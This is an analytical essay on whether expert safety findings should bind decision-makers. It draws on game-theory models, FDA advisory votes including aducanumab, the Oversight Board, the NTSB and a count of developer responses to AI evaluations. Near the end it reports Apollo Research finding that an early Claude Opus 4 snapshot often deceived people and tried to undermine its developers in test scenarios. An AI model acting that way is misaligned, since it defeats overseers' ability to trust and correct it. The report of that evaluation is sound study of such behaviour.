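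If the board cannot check the panel's advice, the earlier calculation applies with the direction of bias reversed. The panel is now the more cautious side, so it wants to make the model sound more dangerous than it is. The credible cutoff moves to x = 0.7, and the board chooses 0.45 after "low" and 0.95 after "high". At the cutoff, both choices are 0.25 away from what the panel wants. The public loses about 0.041, with 0.031 from the vagueness of the advice and 0.01 from the board's lean.

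Evidence is verifiable if the recipient or an outsider can check it without trusting whoever supplied it. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), Navin Kartik contrasts cheap talk with older models in which experts can withhold such evidence but cannot lie about it. Withholding achieves little if the board knows that the panel has evidence. The board would expect a cautious panel to show it any sign of danger, so it would take silence to mean that the model is safe, which is the conclusion the panel least wants it to draw. The panel therefore shows everything. The board learns x and chooses x + 0.1, and the public loses 0.010.

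Finally, if the panel makes the decision itself, it chooses x and the public loses nothing.

| Arrangement | Release chosen | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No panel | 0.6 | 0.093 |
| Advice the board cannot check | 0.45 or 0.95 | 0.041 |
| Evidence the board can fully check | x + 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Binding decision by an unbiased panel | x | 0 |

Most of the improvement is possible without binding the board to follow the advice. Unverifiable advice removes more than half of the original loss, and making the advice verifiable removes three-quarters of the rest. Publication rules and access that let outsiders check a finding may therefore matter more than its legal force.

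The zero in the last row also depends on the panel having no bias. A panel might want x − 0.15 because its members will take the blame for an accident but get no credit for a useful product. If that panel's decisions bind, the public loses 0.15², or 0.0225, which is more than twice the loss from letting the biased board act on verifiable evidence. A binding panel does worse than verifiable advice whenever its bias, in either direction, is larger than the board's. The public is also better off leaving the board free to correct the panel's honest mistakes if the panel is typically wrong by more than 0.1 and the board knows enough to spot every mistake.

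The binding panel in this calculation controls the action as well as the fact. A narrower binding finding would settle only x and leave the board to choose y. The board would then choose x + 0.1, and the public would lose 0.010, as with verifiable evidence. Making a true finding binding therefore adds nothing if the board already accepts the evidence, but it helps if the board would otherwise pretend to disbelieve the evidence or if nobody can check it. Reducing the loss to zero requires another rule that links the fact to an action, such as the promise never to release Model M above a given success rate.

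Making only the panel's factual findings binding also tempts the panel to misreport them. If the board must accept whatever value the panel states, and nobody can check it, a panel that cares about the public does best by reporting x − 0.1, because the board will add its usual 0.1 and arrive at x. The public then gets the right release, but the report is false and the panel is making policy when its job is to find facts.

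### The cost of an override

A rule that lets the board depart from the panel but makes doing so burdensome falls between advice and a binding decision. Aghion and Tirole describe something similar as contingent delegation. A subordinate acts without prior approval, and a superior can reverse the decision, but doing so is very burdensome, as when a legislature impeaches a president. The superior then lets small disagreements pass and steps in only when a lot is at stake.

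Suppose the panel has established x, the board accepts it, and the panel recommends a release of x. Overriding the recommendation costs the board a fixed amount k. The cost might be bad publicity, lost time or the risk of a lawsuit, and legal duties to answer the panel can raise it. If the board follows the recommendation it ends up 0.1 short of the release it wants and loses b². If it overrides, it can choose exactly what it wants and loses only k. It therefore follows the finding when:

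k ≥ b²

If b is 0.1, k has to be at least 0.01, about an eighth of what the board would lose by deciding without information. If b is 0.2, k has to be at least 0.04. Doubling the board's bias quadruples the k needed to make it follow the advice, so a requirement to write a memo might restrain a board that leans slightly toward release but not one whose company will run out of money without a launch.

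A high enough override cost can replace verification. If this cost, k, is at least b², there is an equilibrium in which the panel honestly recommends x and the board follows the recommendation, although it cannot check the evidence. The panel has no reason to exaggerate because the board will do what it recommends, and the board cannot do better by overriding the panel. This works only if the panel shares the public's aim.

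An override cost does not reliably stop bad findings from taking effect either. Suppose k = 0.01 and the board can see when the panel has made a mistake. If the panel is too cautious by 0.05, following it would leave the board 0.15 from its preferred release, at a loss of 0.0225. This exceeds k, so the board overrides the panel and chooses x + 0.1. The public then loses 0.01, compared with 0.0025 if the board had followed the panel. If the panel is too permissive by 0.15, its finding is only 0.05 from what the board wants, so the board follows it and the public loses 0.0225. The board therefore corrects only the mistakes that would take it far enough from its preferred release. A duty to explain overrides would not affect the mistakes it accepts, because there would be no override to explain.

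### Which assumptions matter

The uniform distribution and squared loss simplify the arithmetic, and changing them would change the numbers more than the logic. The assumption that the board chooses from a continuous scale matters much more. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied decisions with only two options and found that the advantage Dessein showed for delegation disappears. When the adviser's bias is small and the decision-maker has no information of its own, unverifiable advice leads to the same decisions as delegation.

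Suppose a board can only release a model or hold it. The public counts the gain from releasing a safe model as equal to the harm from releasing a dangerous one, so the panel says "hold" whenever it puts the chance of safety below 50%. The board counts the gain as one and a half times the harm, so it would release at anything above 40%. They disagree only between 40% and 50%, and a board that hears only "hold" cannot tell whether the model is in that range. If one in four of the models the panel wants to hold is safe, and the harm from a dangerous model is set at 1, releasing one has an expected gain of 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.375, and an expected harm of 0.75. The board therefore follows the panel's advice, even though it has no legal duty to do so and cannot check the panel's finding.

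If the panel had instead reported a 45% chance of safety, the board would have released the model, since 0.45 × 1.5 is more than 0.55. Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities and leave the decision to others therefore has a drawback when the decision-maker leans toward release. A verdict without a probability protects the public in borderline cases, but only because the panel withholds an estimate the board could have used.

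Real release decisions fall somewhere between the two cases. In June, Anthropic had at least two versions and two audiences to choose from. A company can also delay a release, stage it or add classifiers, but boards often vote on a single proposal.

The assumption that the panel knows x and the board knows nothing is the one most clearly false for AI. A developer has the training records, its own tests and often years of experience with earlier models, while an outside panel may have had a few weeks of access. Garfagnini and colleagues find that a decision-maker with private information does better by taking advice than by delegating, because it can combine what both sides know. However, their result concerns the decision-maker's own payoff. A board that leans toward release will use its private information for its own ends, and outsiders will find it hard to tell a well-founded correction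 of the panel's advice from an excuse to ignore it.

In the models above, the bias is also fixed and known. But nobody can measure a board's bias directly, and it probably varies from one AI model to the next. The company and the public both want a harmless model released, and their interests differ only when the model is dangerous. An experiment on this kind of conflict suggests that people are more honest than the simplest theory predicts, except when honesty matters most.

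### How people use advice in experiments

In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (2026), Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof report sessions with 466 participants in Amsterdam, the first of them in 2014. Each "manager" faced a choice of three projects, but only the "worker" paired with that manager knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's best project paid the worker 120 and the manager 10, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The experimenters varied how often this conflict arose. Managers could decide for themselves after receiving a message from the worker, or let the worker choose from either all the projects or only those the manager allowed.

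Workers almost always told the truth when interests were aligned and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted. The messages carried more information than equilibria without random choices would allow, and managers often kept control and relied on the messages. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a modest share of credulous managers may explain part of this, because such managers give calculating workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful.

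When the experimenters required managers to delegate, the managers also adjusted how much they trusted workers. They let workers choose freely among all three projects 66% of the time when the conflict was rarest, but only 13% of the time when it was most common. This fits the theory well but is a mixed result for AI safety, because a developer could report honestly on nine harmless models, earn a good reputation and then mislead a regulator about the tenth. The average quality of its advice would still look high.

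Psychologists have studied a different problem. In most of their experiments the adviser has no reason to mislead anyone, and the question is how much people change their minds. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then gives a final answer. One question from this research, in a study by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), asks for the calories in an orange. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

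weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is the fraction of the way they move from their own estimate to the adviser's, from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). Someone who first estimates 50 calories, sees an adviser's estimate of 90 and settles on 62 has moved 12 of the 40 calories between the two estimates, a weight of 0.3. If the two people are equally good at the task, the decision-maker should usually average their estimates, a weight of 0.5.

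People tend to give advice too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that participants gave advice less weight than their own opinion, a habit now known as egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice*, a later study, describes this as the most consistent finding in the field and notes that averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's usually gives the best results. *Context of advice*, a corresponding thesis chapter, points out that when the adviser is an expert, even an equal split gives the advice too little weight.

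More advisers do not necessarily help. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe earlier experiments in which participants gave roughly the same total weight to other people's opinions whether they saw two, four or eight. If boards behave the same way, a company that commissions eight evaluations instead of two will learn much more but adjust its view by roughly the same small amount. A joint finding with one number might at least make it clearer how much evidence the board is setting aside.

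Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers gain a reputation quickly, but that a good one is easier to lose than to earn. This is awkward for a safety panel, because its warnings are meant to prevent the events they describe. If the board heeds a warning and nothing goes wrong, it may remember the warning as a false alarm.

Discounting evidence could harm the public as much as a conflict of interest. In the earlier example, the board wants x + 0.1 and has verifiable evidence of x. If it moves only halfway from its starting guess of 0.5 toward the evidence before adding its 0.1, the public's loss rises from 0.010, the loss from the board's bias alone, to about 0.031. This threefold increase removes most of the benefit of verifiable evidence over merely advisory words.

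Like a laboratory participant guessing the calories in an orange, a board deciding on a release usually has its own estimate before it receives advice. The company's staff have tested the model, and the board has probably heard their conclusions before it sees the panel's. The comparison is otherwise weak. A laboratory participant works alone, for small stakes, on a question with a known answer, and typically has the same information as the adviser. A board has lawyers, members who can object and weeks to think, all of which might make it discount the panel's advice less. It also has a product to sell, which would tend to make it discount unwelcome findings more.

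Some discounting of advice may be sensible outside the laboratory too. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that they bring habits from a world where trusting the wrong person can do great harm. A release board could defend its caution toward a panel it has never worked with in the same way. That defence is much weaker when the board's own staff can reproduce the panel's evidence, because the board then doesn't have to trust the panel.

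## How often regulators and companies follow expert panels outside AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides the best record of how a decision-maker treats expert advice, because its advisory committees vote in public. Most committee members are doctors and scientists from outside the agency, though some represent patients, consumers or industry. FDA staff and the product's manufacturer present their evidence to the committee. The members question them and usually vote on questions the FDA wrote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

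### Two counts of FDA votes

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), by Audrey Zhang and colleagues, reports that the FDA departed from 22% of 376 committee votes from 2008 to 2015. According to Brennan's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019), the FDA was stricter than its committee in 62 of those cases and more lenient in 21. In 48 of the 62, the FDA turned down a new product that a committee had supported, though 29 of these products later won approval.

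The FDA was less cautious than these totals suggest when committees voted on safety actions, such as adding a warning to a label or taking a product off the market. It departed from 13 of these 27 votes, in 12 cases by failing to act within a year, so it was slower than its advisers both to approve new products and to restrict old ones. Zhang suggested to BioWorld (2019) that the agency might avoid new actions of any kind to protect its credibility. It also has a more innocent reason to wait, since it can ask a company for further studies and a committee can't. Still, the 13 in 27 is more worrying for an AI safety panel than the overall 22%, because some of the panel's warnings will concern models already in use.

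*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only committees on human drugs, which met 409 times from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the FDA had followed 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that the researchers could compare with a clear agency action. For new drugs, the results depended heavily on when the researchers checked.

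| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in line with the vote after one year | FDA in line with the vote in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Do not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The later count leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.)

One year after a committee vote, the FDA had followed yes and no votes about equally often. In the 2022 figures it had followed yes votes much more often, because it kept approving drugs that committees had once opposed. The median time to approval was 700 days after a no vote, compared with 74 days after a yes, and a company could often produce better evidence during the longer wait. The FDA asked committees to vote again on six drugs that had received a no, and all six got a yes.

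The FDA approved another 20 drugs after a negative advisory committee vote without holding a new vote, so the advisers never formally judged any new evidence. A few of these approvals plainly overrode the advisers. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, the committees voted to wait for clinical trial results, and the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived.

The timing of the count may also explain much of the difference between the two studies on safety actions. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA followed 14 of 27 votes, while Daval and colleagues found that it followed 23 of 26. The studies covered different years and products, but Zhang's team also counted only actions the FDA took within a year of the vote. If the FDA added a warning label three years after a vote, Zhang's team would count that as an override and Daval's would count it as agreement, even though patients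 took the drug without the warning in the meantime.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from an advisory committee's vote when the majority was small. They found no link between these departures and members' conflicts of interest, media coverage or statements from public speakers. *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011) similarly found that, in data from 1997 to 2006, a larger share of yes votes made approval more likely and faster.

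None of this shows whether the FDA was right to follow the votes. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) estimated how often the committees themselves were right, using transcripts and voting records from 2007 to 2020. They put the chance of a correct recommendation above 80% for seven of fifteen committees and below 50% for four. These estimates come from a statistical model of how members learn during a meeting, not from how the products later turned out, so their accuracy depends on the model.

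Canen and Iaryczower attribute the four low scores almost entirely to how much worse members thought it was to approve a bad product than to reject a good one, and hardly at all to poor information. Jeffrey wanted to avoid this problem by having scientists report probabilities. An agency that weighs the two errors differently may have good reason to depart from a vote.

### The aducanumab approval

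The FDA's most disputed override concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug targets amyloid plaque, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. In a later analysis, one trial, Study 302, seemed to show that the drug slowed patients' decline, but the other, Study 301, still did not.

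FDA staff and Biogen spent the next year reviewing the data together. Congressional investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them, according to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). The FDA and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA had previously used that format only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement, but its own statisticians had doubts about aducanumab. FDA staff drafted one paragraph of the document and then asked Biogen to move it into the company's section.

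The committee met on 6 November 2020 and voted on four questions. The questions below are shortened from the FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee (PCNS) Meeting* (2020). The first two vote counts come from Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020) and the others from Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

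| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, another trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all this, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

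The first question favoured Biogen, since it told members to ignore the trial that had failed, and most of them still said no.

In April 2021 an internal FDA council also reacted unfavourably to giving the drug standard approval. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, a route for serious diseases that lets it rely on a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as the amount of plaque, that may stand in for how patients fare. After about three weeks of review under this route, the FDA told Biogen of the change, and it approved the drug on 7 June. Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chair the same day in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021). He wrote that aducanumab reduced plaque and that this was "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". He acknowledged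 that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval.

Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, a co-author of the later study by Daval and colleagues, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Several large medical centres and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved or publicly supported studies. Biogen had expected sales of up to $18 billion a year but earned $3 million from the drug in 2021. It withdrew aducanumab from the market in January 2024, when patients had alternatives (AJMC, 2025). The withdrawal doesn't prove that the committee was right about the drug, because few patients could get coverage for it.

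The FDA's own review concluded in May 2021 that a joint briefing document had been inappropriate given how much the agency's offices disagreed. The House investigation followed in December 2022. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) then examined 24 accelerated approvals and reported concerns with three in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. The FDA had granted all three despite doubts from its reviewers, its advisory committees or both. Investigators had picked ten of the 24 because people they interviewed were already worried about them, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often such concerns arise in accelerated approvals generally.

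The FDA might still have approved the drug if the committee's findings had been binding. Binding answers to all four questions would have prevented the FDA from using Study 302 as its primary evidence, but it had already dropped that argument. The approval depended instead on whether reducing plaque would probably slow patients' decline. The FDA had asked the committee whether the drug affected the disease's biology, and nobody voted no, but it never asked whether such an effect would help patients. Whoever chooses a binding panel's questions can therefore keep it from ruling on the most important fact, unless the decision-maker has to consult the panel again when it changes the grounds for its decision.

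### Agreement and influence

The aducanumab case also shows how hard it is to tell whether a committee has influenced an agency's decision. The internal council took much the same view of the ordinary application as the committee had five months earlier. The committee may have persuaded the council, or each may have noticed independently that the two main trials contradicted each other.

The same doubt applies to the 88%. Some agreement would occur by chance, because committees and the FDA both say yes more often than no. In the 2022 figures for new drugs, committees voted yes on 71% and the FDA approved 78%, so unrelated votes and decisions would still match about 62% of the time. The actual figure was 88%, so there is a connection, but two competent groups reading the same trial results would often agree even if neither knew the other's view.

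Suppose two agencies each consult a panel on 100 products. Before the panel votes, Agency A privately disagrees with it on 10 products and Agency B on 40. After the votes, Agency A never changes its mind, while Agency B changes its mind on 30 products. Both agencies end up agreeing with the panel on 90 products, but the panel has no effect on Agency A and changes 30 of Agency B's decisions.

An agency's choice of cases can make the agreement rate misleading in either direction. If the agency refers only its hardest cases, private disagreement should be common, and a high agreement rate would be a sign of influence. The FDA does often call a committee for difficult decisions. But if an agency refers a product it already wants to approve, in order to get experts' public support, agreement is very weak evidence of influence. Daval and colleagues mention this possibility, and also the possibility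 that the advisers convince the agency. Committee members may also work out what the agency wants from its briefing papers and questions, and vote accordingly.

The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets Daval's results as a sign that the FDA uses committees for public legitimacy and avoids recalling them before controversial reversals. The counts are consistent with that interpretation but are not direct evidence of motive, because an agency that was merely short of time would also recall few committees.

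Comparing close votes can partly solve this problem. A drug that wins by 7 to 6 probably has much the same evidence behind it as one that loses by 6 to 7, so a large difference in their approval rates would suggest that the vote itself matters. But there are few such votes, and FDA officials know that the committee was split either way. Lavertu and Weimer tried to account for how the FDA chooses which cases to send to committees by modelling that decision, but they could do so only for products that the agency eventually approved.

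An experiment would show much more clearly how much a panel's report influences officials' decisions. The panel would report on every case, and a lottery would decide whether officials saw the report before or after making a provisional decision. If provisional decisions matched the panel's view 75% of the time without the report and 90% of the time with it, the report would account for 15 percentage points of the agreement. The FDA can't easily do this because its committees meet in public. A company's release board could run the experiment, or at least write down what it intends to do about Model M before opening the panel's report.

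Even this experiment would miss any influence a panel has before its review begins, which can improve the outcome without changing anyone's vote. A drug company may run a better trial because it expects questions from a committee, and an AI developer may fix a safeguard before the testers arrive.

### When the agency stops asking

The FDA has consulted its drug committees less often over time. Daval and colleagues report that the committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. They also cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Even if the FDA followed every vote, the votes could have directly affected only that 6% of the drugs approved in 2021.

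The decline became much steeper in 2025. The health department fired most of the staff who knew how to organise the meetings, according to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. In September George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's top drug regulator, said he wanted to stop holding committee meetings on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that he called them redundant and "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He later appeared to retract this and resigned in November, but the meetings did not resume that year. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills objected to this and to an earlier move to give committee votes less emphasis. It argued that the meetings give the FDA outside views before it decides and help the public understand the decision.

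The investment bank Jefferies counted seven committee meetings in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA departed from three of the seven votes, approving two drugs after a no and rejecting one after a yes. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement for 2020 to 2024 at 16%. Seven is too few to establish that the agency has become more willing to override its advisers, since at the old rate it would still depart from three or more votes in seven about 9% of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is better evidence of a change. (Jefferies must count meetings more narrowly than Daval and colleagues, because it found only five in 2020, so the two series cannot be joined.)

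In 2025 the FDA also tried out "expert panels", which critics called one-sided. After a panel on hormone therapy for menopause, the agency asked manufacturers to remove the strongest warnings from their labels. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the change was "based on" the panel. But the FDA had not put any questions to the panel, so there is no answer to check the agency's decision against. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Daval and Kesselheim have questioned whether such panels comply with the federal law on advisory committees.

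*FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* (2026) reported that the FDA then scheduled its first drug committee meeting in nine months, on two AstraZeneca cancer drugs, for 30 April 2026, and that some analysts called this a "narrow restart". Its vaccine committee was due to meet on 28 May, but only to recommend the formula for the next season's COVID-19 vaccines, BioWorld (2026) reported. An agency can dismiss advisers whose views it dislikes, but not calling a meeting attracts less attention. This is a problem for the theory of override costs, because if consulting is optional, the more embarrassing it is to depart from a vote, the more reason the agency has not to ask for one.

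### Binding and advisory output from the same body

A body that issues both binding and non-binding decisions looks like a natural test of whether legal force matters. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds one such body, the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. When users appeal Meta's decision to remove or keep a post, the board can issue a ruling that binds the company. It also makes recommendations about Meta's general rules, but these are not binding, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains.

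The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations to Meta since 2021 and says that 74% are implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, work it already does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has committed to implementing 80% of 326 recommendations or to exploring whether it can.

Neither figure is a compliance rate, because the board did not cause what Meta was already doing, and a company that promises to explore an idea may still reject it. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that the board counts a recommendation as implemented only after Meta provides proof. That is a better standard, but the 74% also includes unfinished work. Meta's progress report for the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations, of which 21 were complete, 49 in progress and 17 long-term. Meta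 planned no further updates on the other two. The report covers only the recommendations that Meta was still tracking, so the completion rate for all 326 could be higher.

Some recommendations have led to measurable changes for users. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company followed the board's guidance and improved the notices it sends when it removes posts after a government complaint. Over a year, its rate of notifying users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

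Even if Meta obeyed every binding ruling, the gap between 100% and 74% would not measure the effect of making a decision binding. A ruling usually concerns one post, which Meta can easily restore or delete, while a recommendation may require new software or new rules for billions of users. Meta would probably follow more of the rulings even if it were free to ignore both. To isolate the effect of making decisions binding, the board would have to make some equally demanding requests binding and leave others optional.

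Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) presents the same difficulty in a public service. When NICE recommends a drug in a technology appraisal, the National Health Service in England must normally fund it within three months. NICE's clinical guidelines, which describe good care for a condition, carry no such duty. They can also be harder to follow, because a health authority can comply with an appraisal by paying for a drug when a doctor prescribes it, whereas following a guideline may mean changing how thousands of doctors and nurses work. Prescription figures would not measure compliance with an appraisal, since the duty is to make the drug available and doctors still decide who should take it. A fairer comparison would follow one treatment that NICE first recommended in a guideline and later in an appraisal, and measure how much access improved once funding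 became compulsory.

### Accident investigators who cannot regulate

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their causes and sends recommendations to regulators, companies and others, but it cannot make anyone act on its findings. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, and rates ranging from 80.9% to 82.5% for the years in between.

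The published rate never moves by more than 0.4 percentage points from one year to the next. The NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025, and if it reached a verdict on about that many each year, chance alone would typically move an annual rate of 82% by about three points. The figures are therefore probably running totals over many years, in which a bad year would barely show.

The NTSB judges whether the responses to its recommendations are good enough, whereas Meta judges its own responses. The NTSB tracks each recommendation until it closes it, which usually takes several years, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* (2019) reports that the NTSB judged the recipients to have taken acceptable action on four of the eight, an acceptable alternative on one and more than it had asked for on another. It closed one as unacceptable and one because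 a newer recommendation had replaced it. The acceptance rate for this group is therefore six out of eight (75%), or six out of seven (86%) without the replaced recommendation. All eight were on the NTSB's list of its most wanted improvements. The replaced one, a rail recommendation, dated from 2004, so it had been open for about 15 years.

Outsiders who count differently get less flattering results. Journalists found that the NTSB had closed nearly 25% of its recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration over 25 years as unacceptable or superseded, according to the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a newer recommendation may replace an old one for good reasons. Even with an overall rate near 80%, an individual regulator's record can be much worse. The federal rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, by a journalism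 centre's count in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB finished its investigation a year later with 75 findings and 50 recommendations. Some recommendations were still open in July 2026, though six months is not long by the NTSB's standards. That month its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that all 50 were necessary to prevent another such collision. If she is right, a regulator that adopted 41 of them would match the NTSB's usual acceptance rate but still leave passengers exposed to the same kind of accident.

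## What AI developers and governments have done with outside findings

Outside evaluators of AI models have no public record like that of the NTSB, which keeps a recommendation open until it has judged the response. Anyone who wants to know what became of the evaluators' findings has to piece it together from scattered documents. Stephen Casper and three co-authors attempted this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), a study from the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard.

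### Counting the responses

Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers kept only adverse findings that were based on empirical evidence and concerned an identifiable model or developer. Each finding also had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, of which 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

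For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found such a response to 25 findings and none to the other 154 (86%).

Of all 211 findings, 40 (19%) had some documented uptake in government policy, but only one case involved binding action. Governments can act quickly, as the Commerce Department did a day after Amazon's warning about Fable 5, but that warning came from an investor in the developer, not from a published evaluation.

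### Responses that nobody recorded

Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. The 86% would include cases where a company fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without mentioning who had found the problem, so it is not the share of warnings that companies ignored.

A simple equation shows how much this matters:

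share with a documented response = share acted on × share of those actions that the company documents and credits

Companies have documented and credited action on 14% of the findings. The share they actually acted on can't be determined from this figure alone, because it depends on how much of their action they document and credit. If they document and credit all of it, they acted on 14% of the findings. If they do so for half, they acted on 28%, and if for a quarter, 56%. If they do so for only one action in seven, they acted on nearly all of the findings.

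Companies have reasons not to disclose how they responded to outside findings. A detailed account of a repaired safeguard may help the next attacker, and admitting a serious flaw may help someone who wants to sue. But companies also get good publicity from thanking a government institute for its help, so these reasons don't establish that they hide most of what they do.

A system card would be the usual place to credit an outside finding, but system cards mostly cover the developer's own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. A developer could easily make a change because of an outside finding and credit its own testing in the card, perhaps correctly if its tests had found the same fault.

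The 25 documented responses are also uncertain, because a company may announce a mitigation that doesn't work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. So fewer than 14% of findings may have led to an effective repair, although more than 14% probably led to some action.

The researchers also had to judge whether each hazard was significant and whether a response, such as adding one more classifier, was proportionate to it. But mistakes of this kind would have to be very common to reverse the result. If the researchers had wrongly rejected the company's response to one in five of the 154 findings, 123 of the 179 (69%) would still have no adequate documented response. The requirement that the company publicly credit the finding probably affects the total much more.

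As with the FDA votes, the count depends on when it was made. A finding published in August 2026 had less than four months to draw a response before the study appeared. Developers also replace their models often, so if a weakness reported in 2023 disappeared in the next model, the company may never have connected the improvement to the report.

The study also starts from published reports, and developers have some control over what gets published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outside testers, which require them to get written approval before publishing their work and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If a tester privately reports a flaw, the public may never hear of it, whether OpenAI repairs it before launch or does nothing. Leaving out repaired flaws makes companies look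 less responsive than they are, while leaving out ignored ones makes them look more responsive. Nobody outside the companies can say which kind of omission is more common.

The study's biggest limitation for choosing between advisory and binding findings is that most of the evaluators had no formal route to whoever decided on a release. An academic who publishes a new jailbreak cannot make a release board read the paper or answer it, so most of these findings had less force than they would under even a duty to consult. The 86% figure therefore applies to advice in its weakest form. Because the study includes only one case of binding action, it can't show how much better a stronger form would do.

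Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. That is plausible, and the missing records are a reason to require follow-up, since a regulator that made companies report what they had done would at least have those records. But the count does not test the proposal, because it includes no comparable group of findings that companies had to respond to.

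### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4 is the best-known example of an evaluator telling a developer not to release a model. Before Anthropic launched the model in May 2025, it gave Apollo an early snapshot, a version saved partway through development. Apollo tested the snapshot in scenarios where deceiving people would help it pursue a goal. The snapshot deceived people so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, either internally or externally. Apollo also thought that the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice.

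Anthropic published the advice in its system card for Claude Opus 4. The company said that its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early snapshots, which followed the instructions in their prompts much too readily, and that further training had largely fixed the problem. It then released a later version, but the system card did not include a repeat of Apollo's tests on that version.

Anthropic followed the advice literally, in that it never put the snapshot on sale. But developers don't normally sell early snapshots, so the advice may not have changed what Anthropic did. The public had only Anthropic's word on whether the finished model still had the fault. Apollo's influence is also hard to isolate. Anthropic had noticed the problem itself, so Apollo may have confirmed the need for a repair that was already under way, much as the FDA's internal council may have reached its view of aducanumab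 without help from the advisory committee.

### Flaws that a developer could repair

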